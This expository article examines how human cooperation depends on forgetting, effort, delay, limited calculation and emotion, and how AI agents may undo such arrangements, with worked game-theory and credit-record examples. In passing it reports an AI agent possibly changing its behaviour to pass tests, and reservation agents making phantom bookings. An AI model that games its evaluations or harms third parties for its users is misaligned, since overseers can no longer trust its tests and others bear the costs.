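# Human cooperation that relies on forgetting, effort, delay, limited calculation and emotion, and how it fares among AI agents

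## What it means for cooperation to depend on a human limit

Some human cooperation works partly because people find certain things difficult or impossible. People forget old injuries, skip checks that would take an afternoon, wait days for an answer, plan only a few steps ahead, and feel anger or guilt that they do not fully control. These are cognitive limits, which restrict what a person can remember, check, communicate, calculate or feel free to do, or make doing it take effort. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. It may have weaker forms of these limits or none at all, so arrangements that rely on them may stop working.

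In US consumer credit, for example, federal law requires credit reporting agencies to leave out bankruptcies after ten years and most other adverse items after seven (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Criminal convictions stay on the report. The time limits do not apply when the report is for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or a job paying $75,000 or more. A lender who reads a report with these omissions may lend to someone it would have rejected after seeing the full history. Many countries have similar restrictions, and Elul and Gottardi (2015), in *Bankruptcy*, conclude from a model of repeated lending that this kind of forgetting has to come from regulation. Any loans that depend on the lender not knowing about an old default might not be made if the lender has an AI agent that can find and keep the full history.

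### The dilemma and its repetition

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and the other player gains 2. One player's payoffs are as follows.

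| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both defect, they get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues gave six language models this game and three other social dilemmas, each played only once, and the models defected throughout.

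The calculation changes in a repeated game, where the same players meet many times and each can reward or punish what the other did before. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. (The same symbol can stand for how much the players value the future.) Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects once, and from then on defects for ever. Someone who keeps cooperating with such a partner expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which comes to 2/(1 − δ). Someone who defects at the start gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

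2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. This threshold equals (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), the gain from cheating once divided by the gap between the cheat's payoff and the payoff under punishment. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and steady cooperation is worth 20, compared with 12 for cheating. At δ = 0.25, cheating is worth more, 3.33 compared with 2.67. Permanent punishment is the harshest possible in this game, so no milder rule can keep both players cooperating when δ is below 1/2.

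The players must also not know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Both foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This step-by-step collapse of an arrangement, as each party anticipates the step after it, is called unravelling.

So far a limit looks like a handicap, because a player who forgets a defection, or cannot observe it, cannot punish it. Any argument that limits help has to start from the many outcomes the calculation leaves open. According to the folk theorem, patient enough players can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game must be able to produce the pattern, and each player must get more than they could secure if the others treated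 them as badly as possible. Full cooperation meets these conditions, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however high δ is, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting.

Laboratory subjects reach both outcomes. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, who played several repeated games each. In the first round of the seventh game, 49% cooperated where an equilibrium could support cooperation, against 14% where none could. Repetition therefore matters, but about half the subjects still defected even when an equilibrium could support cooperation, and part of the reason seems to be the fear of cooperating alone. To account for this, Dal Bó and Fréchette also apply a stricter condition, under which cooperation must have the higher expected payoff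 against a partner who is equally likely to follow the permanent-punishment rule or to always defect. For the payoffs above, this raises the required δ from 1/2 to 2/3. Cooperation reached 56% in the games that met the stricter condition and 16% in those that did not.

People's expectations of each other therefore matter as much as their potential gains. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) even define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of models of large populations, emphasises that the reach of cooperation depends on who interacts with whom, what they can know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. A bad memory or a slow postal service affects all three, so human limits can influence which equilibrium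 a society selects.

### Five limits and a test

The table illustrates each limit with one everyday arrangement. In any real case, the limit might matter less than it appears to.

| Limit | Arrangement | What the limit may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Neighbours lend each other tools again, years after a quarrel | The grievance fades and the punishment stops |
| Costly effort and checking | An employer takes a careful application letter as a sign of interest | Writing it costs an evening, which the half-interested will not spend |
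| Slow communication | Business partners conduct a dispute by post | Tempers cool before the reply arrives |
| Bounded calculation | Colleagues help each other on a project with a fixed end date | Nobody reasons back from the last day |
| Emotional commitment | A shopkeeper refuses an insulting offer that it would pay to accept | Suppliers expect the refusal and offer more |

The application letter is a costly signal, an act that shows a hidden quality because people who lack the quality would find the act too burdensome. The shopkeeper's pride works as a commitment device, which makes a threat credible by removing the option to back down. In the colleagues' case, there is laboratory evidence that cooperation does not unravel all the way back to the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that subjects in games with a known last round often cooperate far more at the start than at the end.

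Three questions help to decide whether an arrangement of this kind is at risk.

1. What work does the limit do in the mechanism?
2. Do agents, as people actually deploy them, lack the limit?
3. Can something else do the same work?

We can test whether cooperation depends on a human limit by asking which part of the calculation would change without it. If a player punishes a defection for two rounds and then forgets it, rather than punishing forever, the δ needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 because the penalty for cheating is smaller. However, an accidental defection then leads to only two bad rounds instead of ending cooperation for good. Forgetting therefore helps if accidents are common and δ is well above 0.62, but if accidents are rare and δ is 0.55, it destroys cooperation that permanent punishment would have sustained. The neighbours in the table may have made up simply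 because both needed a ladder, in which case their cooperation didn't depend on forgetting.

The credit file shows why the other two questions need separate answers. Computers held the records long before AI agents existed, so an AI agent adds nothing to the credit agency's memory. A statute already substitutes for human forgetting, but it binds the agencies that compile reports and does not mention what a lender keeps in its own files. An AI agent that searches those files thoroughly could recover what the report leaves out.

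### What agents do and do not lack

AI agents have cognitive limits too. A language model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, the window is one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the longest output is 128,000 tokens. A busy agent can fill that window, and a new session starts without the old one's contents unless the surrounding software supplies them. However, that software can log every message, and agents can write things down. Anthropic reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 improved its outputs on long tasks by using its own notes.

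How much an agent remembers is therefore largely a design choice. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the history length, the number of past rounds an agent can see when it decides, from 0 to 80. A longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Designers also have practical reasons to restrict memory. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent ran for seven simulated days with different components removed. When every fact the agent observed became a lasting memory, the agent became much less able to act. Never deleting anything did not cause this harm over the week, though the agent accumulated 68.5% more records of current conditions. The evidence is thin, with only three runs per version, and it suggests that filtering what enters memory matters more than forgetting.

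AI agents may be able to prove that they have forgotten something, which people cannot do. A software agent could keep a hidden copy of a secret, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out, but technology that provably deletes secrets after use could rule that out and let the agent commit to forgetting.

Effort comes closer to disappearing among AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, while designers can in principle build agents with no wish to shirk. Running an agent still costs money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so writing a 1,000-token job application letter costs 4 cents, plus the cost of any reading and reasoning beforehand. At that price, an employer can hardly take the letter as proof that the applicant is interested in the job.

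How fast AI agents can cooperate depends largely on who else is involved. Human communication has a natural rate limit, as Hadfield and Koh note, whereas artificial agents can pass information to each other almost instantly. But an agent that needs a human manager's approval still has to wait as long as the manager takes. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) suggests deliberately keeping some of that slowness, using rate limits to stop tireless systems from outpacing the people they work with.

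Calculation and emotion are the hardest limits to judge from the outside. Agents can work through many more possibilities than a person can, but they still make mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once. They also cite evidence that when language models depart from textbook rationality, their biases can resemble those of people. An agent trained on human writing may therefore reproduce a human limit that its design doesn't impose. The grudge-like behaviour of some models in experiments by Liu and colleagues looks like an example.

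### Who deals with whom

When agents deal only with other agents, none of them has the human limit, and the repeated-game model applies fairly directly as long as each agent can recognise its partner. Trivedi and colleagues argue that deployed systems often fail this condition, because interactions are anonymous or pass through intermediaries, and operators can retrain a system or hide behind a shell. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how common this is, but the logic is sound. If a cheat can return under a new name, the threat of punishment does little to deter it, even when every log is perfect.

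An agent acting for a person is in a different position, because it serves the person's interests without some of the person's restraint. A human assistant may refuse a dishonest instruction that an artificial one carries out, and research reviewed in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that delegation to machines can make dishonesty easier for this reason. Agents can also cause trouble by serving their users loyally. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when rival reservation agents make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty. The users end up in a social dilemma that none of them chose.

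When people or offices receive what agents produce, the limit disappears on only one side. An applicant's letter now takes seconds to write, but the employer still has only an afternoon to read all the letters. People also treat a machine differently once they know it is one. Yasseri and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which bots got more cooperation from human partners than humans did, but the advantage disappeared when the experimenters disclosed that they were bots. Other studies in their review found that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine. Results from games between agents may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when an agent deals with a person. The review as a whole finds that AI neither consistently weakens nor consistently strengthens cooperation.

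More cooperation is not always better. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in the payoff table's sense, but their customers, who have no move in the game, pay more. If slow messages and poor records once made such cartels hard to sustain, those limits protected customers, who lose that protection when agents remove the limits.

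## Three views: the limits support cooperation, obstruct it, or can be replaced

Writers on AI disagree about what human limits do, and therefore about whether people lose anything when a limit disappears. Some believe that institutions depend on these limits and will fail without them. Others, mostly economists, see the limits as obstacles to good deals. A third view is that a limit matters only for the purpose it served, which a contract, a registry or a deliberate delay may serve instead.

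### Institutions built around human limits

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and submitted the output. In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author treat this as one case of a general problem. The magazine had relied on the difficulty of writing to keep the number of stories manageable, and once writing became easy, the editors could not keep up. Newspapers, journals, courts and legislatures have had similar floods. The legal scholar Harry Surden calls obstacles like the difficulty of writing structural constraints, because they restrain people without a rule.

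Many recipients now use AI to sort what other people's AI has written, which starts an arms race. Schneier and his co-author don't want writing to become difficult again. Rich people could always hire someone to write for them, and researchers whose first language isn't English often had to pay for help with their papers. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist sending many letters in the names of separate citizens. Clarkesworld eventually reopened, saying it could tell human stories from AI-written ones, but Schneier and his co-author doubt that any editor or software can keep doing so.

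Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The two law professors are writing about the rule of law, universities and the free press, which they think depend on people building expertise, arguing over decisions and forming ties with each other. An employee who takes over a colleague's job learns how the work is done and adapts it to new circumstances, and this handover ends when software does the job. When a person makes a decision, they can pause over it and others can contest it, but a patient whose insurer uses an AI filter to refuse bills may learn only that care now costs more. Hartzog and Silbey also point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. They doubt that an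 AI system, which has nothing at stake, would defy its superiors in this way.

Only part of this argument is about limits, namely that slow, effortful work gives people time to learn and to object. The rest is about what people contribute. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were already fragile, and that slow and expensive ones lose the public's trust. Their evidence is also thin for such a sweeping conclusion. They cite early research suggesting that generative AI can make people less critical of their own work, and a survey about shoddy AI-made work, but neither shows an institution failing. In the survey, 50% of people who had received such work from a colleague came to see the colleague as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy.

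Brunnermeier (2026) gives a more precise version of the first view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers. Nobody can check everything an auditor or a banker tells them, but people rely on experts anyway because somebody else can judge the expert's work, notice serious departures and impose consequences. This works as long as people think in similar ways. A fund manager and a client may know different facts, but each can follow the other's reasoning.

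An AI agent trained on human writing may predict people well, while people cannot follow how it decides. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win. (The move is also some evidence against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI systems rarely produce anything truly original.) The asymmetry ended once the commentators worked out the move's logic, so people can sometimes come to understand an AI's decisions.

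Until they do, delegation is riskier than it used to be. A client who worries about a human trader's motives can use audits, a suitable bonus and the threat of dismissal. An audit of an AI trader may turn up nothing that the client can interpret, and the AI has no career to lose. Its explanations come from the same opaque process as its trades. Testing is also less reliable for an AI agent than for a drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and they could trust the trials because a drug doesn't change its behaviour to pass one, as an AI agent might. Brunnermeier presents all this as a bad scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He would like researchers to measure the gap in understanding, since its size is still unknown.

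### Limits as transaction costs

The second view is that the limits obstruct cooperation by preventing some deals from being made. Economists call the time and money needed to find a partner, agree terms, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it transaction costs. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that without transaction costs, and if everyone knew who held which rights, people would reach the most valuable outcome by bargaining, whoever held the rights at the start.

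Suppose a factory's smoke does $1,000 of damage a year to a neighbour's laundry business, and a filter costs $600 a year to hire. If the factory has the right to emit smoke, the neighbour can offer it $800 to use the filter, which leaves each of them $200 better off. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory hires the filter at its own expense, because the neighbour would want at least $1,000 to put up with the smoke. The air ends up clean in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays.

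Now suppose that the bargaining takes meetings, measurements and a lawyer's letter, at a cost of $250 to each side. The deal would create $400 in value but cost $500 to negotiate, so a factory with the right to emit smoke goes on emitting it. (If the neighbour had a right to clean air, the factory would have to install the filter without any bargaining, so the law's starting point matters more when bargaining is expensive.) If AI agents could bargain for $20 a side, the deal would go through and leave $360 to share. In this example, the expense of people's time does nothing useful and only prevents a deal that would reduce the smoke.

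Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply this way of thinking to whole markets. Agents may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Some of the benefit would go to people whose limits others have exploited. For example, many customers choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and the companies profit. An agent that worked out the likely bill in advance would make it much harder for companies to profit this way.

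Agents could also make some forms of cooperation practical for the first time. Economists have long known of a procedure called deferred acceptance for matching workers with employers. Workers apply to their favourite employer first, employers provisionally keep the best applicants, and those they reject apply to the next employer on their list. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. But the procedure needs long rankings, which few people will write. In a study by three of the paper's authors, online workers described in ordinary language which tasks they liked. A language model used these descriptions to rank large sets of tasks more accurately than people ranked smaller sets themselves.

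In another of their examples, a job applicant wants to ask about maternity leave but fears that the question will count against her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question, the employer learns nothing about the applicant when her agent asks this one.

Shahidi and colleagues concede that easier transactions can also make markets worse, for example by causing congestion. Each job applicant gains by applying to more firms, but many firms now report receiving several times as many applications as in earlier years, which makes it harder to pick the right person. This is a social dilemma among the applicants, and the effort of applying used to limit it.

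Obfuscation is another problem. Online sellers found ways to make their offers hard to compare, and price differences persisted even though many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shopping agents may meet similar tactics, and some publishers already write their pages to influence language models. Applications and messages also stop working as signals of effort once agents can send them with almost none. Even the case for removing limits includes a plan to replace this one, since Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to have to make up for the lost effort, perhaps by charging people to post.

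### When both sides work harder

Coase's factory and neighbour can both gain by cooperating, but in a lawsuit one side's gain is mostly the other's loss, and cheaper legal work may help neither. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that when both parties become more productive, each has to do more to get the same result. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and motions, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement. AI can make the outputs much cheaper without reducing the cost of the outcomes.

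A standard model of contests shows how this can happen. Suppose two parties fight over $100,000, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. If a page costs c dollars, a party that files x pages against an opponent's y pages expects to gain

100,000 · x/(x + y) − c·x.

Each party keeps adding pages until one more would cost as much as it adds to the party's expected winnings, which happens when 100,000 · y/(x + y)² = c. The parties face the same costs, so x = y, and each files 25,000/c pages. At $100 a page, each files 250 pages and spends $25,000. At $10 a page, each files 2,500 pages and still spends $25,000. Each party wins half the time in both cases, but the judge has to read 5,000 pages instead of 500.

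Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. In American litigation, the parties must give each other relevant documents before trial. This process is called discovery, and its designers hoped it would be cooperative and lead to settlements. Computers made documents easier to search but created far more of them. Lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by requesting too many documents, or by hiding the useful pages among useless ones.

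Curl and colleagues cite a survey in which Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Both figures come from groups that often pay for discovery and may want less of it. Curl and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence can't establish what digitisation caused.

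The argument has limits. Drawing up a will usually involves no opponent, so cheaper legal work should make wills cheaper. More legal work might also help courts reach the right answer more often, a benefit the contest model doesn't include. Curl and colleagues are unsure whether that benefit would outweigh the harm of overloading judges, who would have to take longer over each case or hand more of the work to assistants.

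### Replacing what the limit did

Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents will need new market institutions because people built today's for people. Legal identity is one example. People who trade only with neighbours know whom they are dealing with. As trade and cities grew, personal acquaintance was no longer enough, and states began to register people. In China, the Qin dynasty imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to collect taxes. Nobody has yet built an equivalent system for AI agents.

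One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for what it does. However, the law seldom holds people liable for things they could not foresee, and someone who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it will do. Another option is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a corporation. The agent would then have to own assets that a court could seize.

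Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains when their interests partly conflict, and they look for tools that agents can use with each other. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2022 experiment in which programs that learn from rewards cooperated more once they could write formal contracts. Another tool is a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of the agents who hand over their moves to it. It cooperates only if every agent has done so.

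Agents could also cooperate in a way that people cannot, by reading each other's code. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". With the payoffs used earlier, two such programs earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else meets a defecting opponent and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The rule gives them a reason to cooperate that would otherwise come from a long relationship. But each side has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and under this rule even a trivial difference between the two programs ends cooperation.

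Informal understandings are harder to replace. Human contracts never cover everything, and people fill the gaps with shared norms and concern for the future of the relationship. Hadfield and Koh leave open how to build agents that can do the same.

The freedom to design agents can prevent a deal. A negotiator who is less eager to agree often gets better terms, and an AI agent's owner can choose how readily it agrees. Suppose the factory and the neighbour each send an agent that rejects anything less than $300 of the $400 gain. Either agent would do well against a flexible opponent, but together they demand $600, so the smoke continues even though bargaining was almost free. Hadfield and Koh warn that a race to design tougher agents could waste gains in this way.

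A replacement can also deliberately restore the old limit. Brunnermeier proposes that financial markets keep a separate venue for slow, simple orders, so that people can keep trading if the fast venue full of AI traders breaks down. He also suggests making collusion harder with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short time and then execute them together. Traders in a cartel would find it harder to see who broke their agreement and to punish them quickly. He accepts that splitting the market makes it less efficient in normal times.

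### Where the views part

One disagreement is about whether an arrangement needs the limit or just developed alongside it. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions do need such limits, and expect AI to damage institutions even when people deploy it as well as possible. For the factory and its neighbour, the difficulty of bargaining was plainly incidental. Clarkesworld falls somewhere in between. The magazine needed a manageable number of stories from people who cared about them, and the difficulty of writing kept the number down and deterred people who didn't care. A submission fee would also reduce the number, but it would turn away good writers who couldn't pay and let in careless ones who could. A replacement can therefore achieve most of what the old limit did and still change who takes part.

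The views also differ on whether both parties lose the limit. Suppose one side in the lawsuit can produce pages for $10 each, while the other still pays $100. In the model, the first side then files about 826 pages and the second about 83, and the first side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%. Each side spends only about $8,300, because the weaker side largely gives up. When both sides had cheap pages, they wasted money, but the result was as fair as it had been when pages were expensive for both.

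Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents will narrow such gaps by giving every user the bargaining power of someone who makes deals all the time. Agents could do this in American debt collection, where, according to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. Schneier and his co-author think the effect depends on who uses the technology, since a tool that helps a citizen write to a legislator can also help a company pose as thousands of citizens. Brunnermeier's asymmetry would remain even if everyone had an equally good agent, because owners might not understand their own agents either.

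Even a good replacement may not be built if whoever must pay for it gets too little of the benefit. Suppose an identity check would cost a platform $1 million and prevent $3 million of fraud, but only $500,000 of those losses would have fallen on the platform. The platform will not build it, although everyone together would gain $2 million. Brunnermeier sees the same problem among AI companies, which do not bear all the harm when their products weaken public trust. Hartzog and Silbey add that organisations weaken protective rules when people are under pressure to make money or finish quickly. Law firms that bill by the hour even earn more when there is more work.

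Adoption is easier when those who pay for the replacement also benefit from it. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, now lets website owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. The owners bear the cost of the extra traffic, so they have a strong reason to use the feature. It is harder to get people to adopt a system that scans irises to prove that each account belongs to a different person, because the system achieves little until most people have joined. Where most of the benefit goes to others, legislators may have to impose the replacement, as they did with time limits on American credit reports.

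## Does forgetting sustain trust or weaken it?

The law enforces forgetting in several ways besides the time limits on American credit reports. Limitation periods stop people from suing over a wrong after a set number of years, even if the evidence survives. Many places seal old criminal convictions so that ordinary background checks don't show them. Bhaskar and Thomas (2017), in *The Design of Credit Information Systems*, count 24 US states with "ban the box" laws, which prevent employers from asking job applicants about past convictions unless these relate directly to the job. They also mention the European Court of Justice's ruling that people can make search engines delete old records about them.

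Some of these rules would still work if AI agents had perfect memories. Even if an agent remembers every detail of an old dispute, its owner cannot win a claim after the limitation period, because the court will refuse it. Sealing a conviction offers less protection, because an employer's agent may find an old newspaper report of the trial.

Much of the evidence on legal forgetting comes from credit. Of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in 2007, more than 90% limited how long lenders could see a default. The US Congress debated such limits before it passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Elul and Gottardi report that supporters wanted to give people a fresh start, thought old information was less reliable, and pointed out that computers had little storage space, which is no longer a constraint. Opponents replied that borrowers would have less reason to repay, and that honest borrowers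 would subsidise dishonest ones.

### A reputation worth protecting

Elul and Gottardi's model includes both the fresh start and the weaker reason to repay. Business owners borrow one unit of money each period for a project that either succeeds or returns nothing. Some owners are safe and always succeed, while the rest are risky and succeed more often if they make an effort, which they would rather avoid. Lenders see only the credit record, not the owner's type or effort, and competition makes them charge just enough to break even.

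In one of their numerical examples, the loan is 1 and a successful project returns 3. A risky owner succeeds 43% of the time with effort, which costs 0.15, and 33% of the time without it. With effort, the project returns 1.29 on average, which leaves 0.14 after the loan and the effort. Without effort, it returns 0.99 on average, slightly less than the loan.

Suppose a lender knows an owner is risky. To break even, it must ask for 1/0.43, or 2.33, which leaves the owner 0.67 after a success. Effort raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points, so it is worth about 0.065 to the owner, less than it costs. The owner would not make the effort, and the lender foresees this and refuses the loan. Since only risky owners ever fail in this model, a single recorded failure permanently prevents an owner from borrowing. Cancelling the debt does not help, because lenders still know from the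 failure that the owner is risky.

Now suppose the failure is deleted from the record, and half of all borrowers with the same record are safe. Lenders then break even by asking for 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43), or 1.40. A risky owner keeps 1.60 after a success, which makes effort worth about 0.155, slightly more than it costs. Deleting the failure therefore makes a worthwhile loan possible. If later failures might stay on the record, the owner also has a good reputation to protect.

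The drawback is that owners who have not yet failed know that a failure may disappear. In the model, a risky owner makes the effort if

c/(π₁ − π₀) ≤ (R − r) + β[V(success) − q·V(now)].

Here c is the cost of effort, and π₁ and π₀ are the chances of success with and without it. R − r is what the owner keeps after repaying, and β is the weight on the future. V is the value of future borrowing with a given record, and q is the chance that the record omits a failure. A higher q reduces the right-hand side because an owner whose failure is omitted keeps the present record instead of losing all future borrowing.

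Elul and Gottardi find that forgetting raises welfare mainly when effort is not too hard for borrowers and risky borrowers are not too common. In the example, if 5% of new borrowers are safe, the best policy is to forget roughly 64% of failures. Forgetting every failure is best when safe borrowers are common enough for low interest rates alone to motivate the rest. By their formula, a safe share of roughly 66% among new borrowers is enough in this example. If effort guaranteed success, so that every default was the borrower's own fault, forgetting would never help.

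No lender will choose on its own to forget past failures. If it charged 1.40 to a borrower it knew to be risky, it would get back only 0.60 on average for each unit lent, and the safe borrowers in the same group would have to cover the loss. A competitor that still checked the old records could turn away borrowers who had failed before and offer everyone else a lower rate, so the forgetting rule has to bind every lender.

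Forgetting also has to be effective, and Elul and Gottardi's model assumes that lenders can learn about old failures only from the credit bureau. They note that lenders who remembered their own former customers would gain an advantage over other lenders and make a fresh start harder.

### Who gains and who pays

Lenders respond quickly when a bankruptcy disappears from an American credit file. The economist David Musto found in 2004 that borrowers' credit scores rose by 19% and their credit card limits by $1,800, at least among people with few other bad marks. These borrowers later defaulted more often than others with the same score. Musto concluded that the law requiring the removal does harm by hiding useful information. Elul and Gottardi point out that his findings also fit their model, in which the law can do good, so the findings alone don't show whether the law is harmful.

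Later American studies have mixed results on the risk. Bhaskar and Thomas describe one that found no rise in missed payments after bankruptcies disappeared from credit files, and another that found the deleted bankruptcies still predicted missed payments. In Sweden, total lending and the default rate both rose after a change that shortened how long credit bureaus could report defaults. Lenders also became stricter with people who had poor records.

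A Chilean law provides evidence on who bears the cost when defaults are forgotten. In February 2012 it made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of the country's adults. It covered everyone whose recorded defaults totalled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). Banks could still see these people's defaults on bank loans, but no longer their unpaid department store cards or bounced cheques.

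Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used machine learning to predict how much each borrower would cost a lender, with and without the deleted records. They compared people whose predicted cost rose or fell without the records with people whose predicted cost stayed the same. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among those whose predicted cost fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted cost rose. The second group was larger, and total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months.

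The people whose predicted cost rose most were relatively poor, seldom owned a home and had no defaults. In most other ways they resembled the people whose defaults had disappeared, so banks could no longer tell the two groups apart. An AI lender that predicted risk better from the remaining data would shift less of the burden onto people who had always paid but would also give defaulters less of a fresh start.

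Chile deleted the records only once, and bureaus recorded later defaults as before, so the study cannot show how a permanent time limit affects people's reasons to repay. Liberman and colleagues also lacked data on the interest rates of individual loans, and did not count the value to borrowers of knowing that a future default would eventually be erased. They estimate that the deletion lowered welfare under a range of assumptions about how lenders set prices. At the least, their results show that deleting one group's records can harm another group that is no richer.

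### Why a vague record can work better than an exact one

An ordinary time limit on credit records keeps a default visible until a known date. Bhaskar and Thomas show that this can be worse than keeping a vaguer record, because lenders can work out whose default is about to be erased.

In this model, a lender and a borrower meet only once, and the lender cares only about getting that loan repaid. Borrowers are sometimes unable to repay. When they are able to, their only reason to repay is that later lenders will refuse them while a default is on record. The exclusion should be temporary, because even borrowers who mean to repay will sometimes default.

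In the paper's worked example, a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who plans to repay and 3 to one who plans to default, so planning to default gains the borrower 2. Borrowers have bad luck 10% of the time and value the next period at 90% of the present one. A borrower excluded for three periods would lose 1.76 in expected future loans, which is less than the gain from defaulting. A borrower excluded for four periods would lose 2.13, so four periods is the shortest exclusion that deters default.

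Suppose that lenders can see the exact date of every default in the last four periods. The exclusion then unravels.

1. A borrower who defaulted four periods ago will have a clean record in the next period unless there is a new default. This borrower has as much to lose as someone whose record is already clean, and so would repay a loan.
2. A lender can see this and makes the loan, because it is profitable. In practice, exclusion now lasts three periods.
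3. A borrower who defaulted three periods ago is now one period away from getting loans again. The same reasoning applies, and exclusion shrinks to two periods.
4. The argument repeats until no exclusion is left. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, so nobody lends to anyone.

In the example, the punishment stops deterring default at the second step, because borrowers lose less from three periods of exclusion than the 2 they gain by defaulting. Each loan is sensible for the lender who makes it, but together the loans remove the punishment that made lending safe. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that there is no lending in any equilibrium that is robust to small random changes in the players' payoffs.

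A coarser record prevents this. Suppose lenders can see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last four periods, and they refuse everyone who has. The table uses the same example to show what would happen if a lender lent to one of these borrowers anyway.

| Periods until the record is clean | Expected cost of a new default | Gain from defaulting | Borrower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 2 | Repay |
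| 2 | 1.51 | 2 | Default |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2 | Default |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2 | Default |

Recent defaulters have little to lose by defaulting again, because they face a long exclusion anyway. Only one in four borrowers with a bad record would repay, and the lender cannot tell which ones. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a deliberate default costs it more than 1/3, lending to this group loses money on average. The lender therefore keeps excluding all of them. About 71% of borrowers have a clean record at any time, and they repay whenever they can.

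When a default costs lenders less than that, they are tempted to lend to people with bad records. If the cost is 0.315, the record would have to cover 30 periods to deter every lender, which would leave only a quarter of borrowers with clean records. A milder remedy is to stop lenders from approaching borrowers and make borrowers apply instead, at a small cost. A loan is worth more to someone who plans to default, so an application from a person with a bad record suggests that they plan to default again.

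Real credit files show dates, yet lending has not collapsed. One likely reason is that borrowers differ in how risky they are, whereas in the basic model they differ only in their history. A lender who takes an old default as a sign of a risky person will refuse to lend even when the default is about to drop off the file. The studies that Bhaskar and Thomas reviewed had not examined whether lending increases just before a bankruptcy disappears from the file. Loan officers may also never have looked for borrowers whose defaults are about to expire. If so, an AI agent could easily find them by sorting the files by expiry date, and records would have to be less precise about dates to prevent this.

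### Grudges in repeated games

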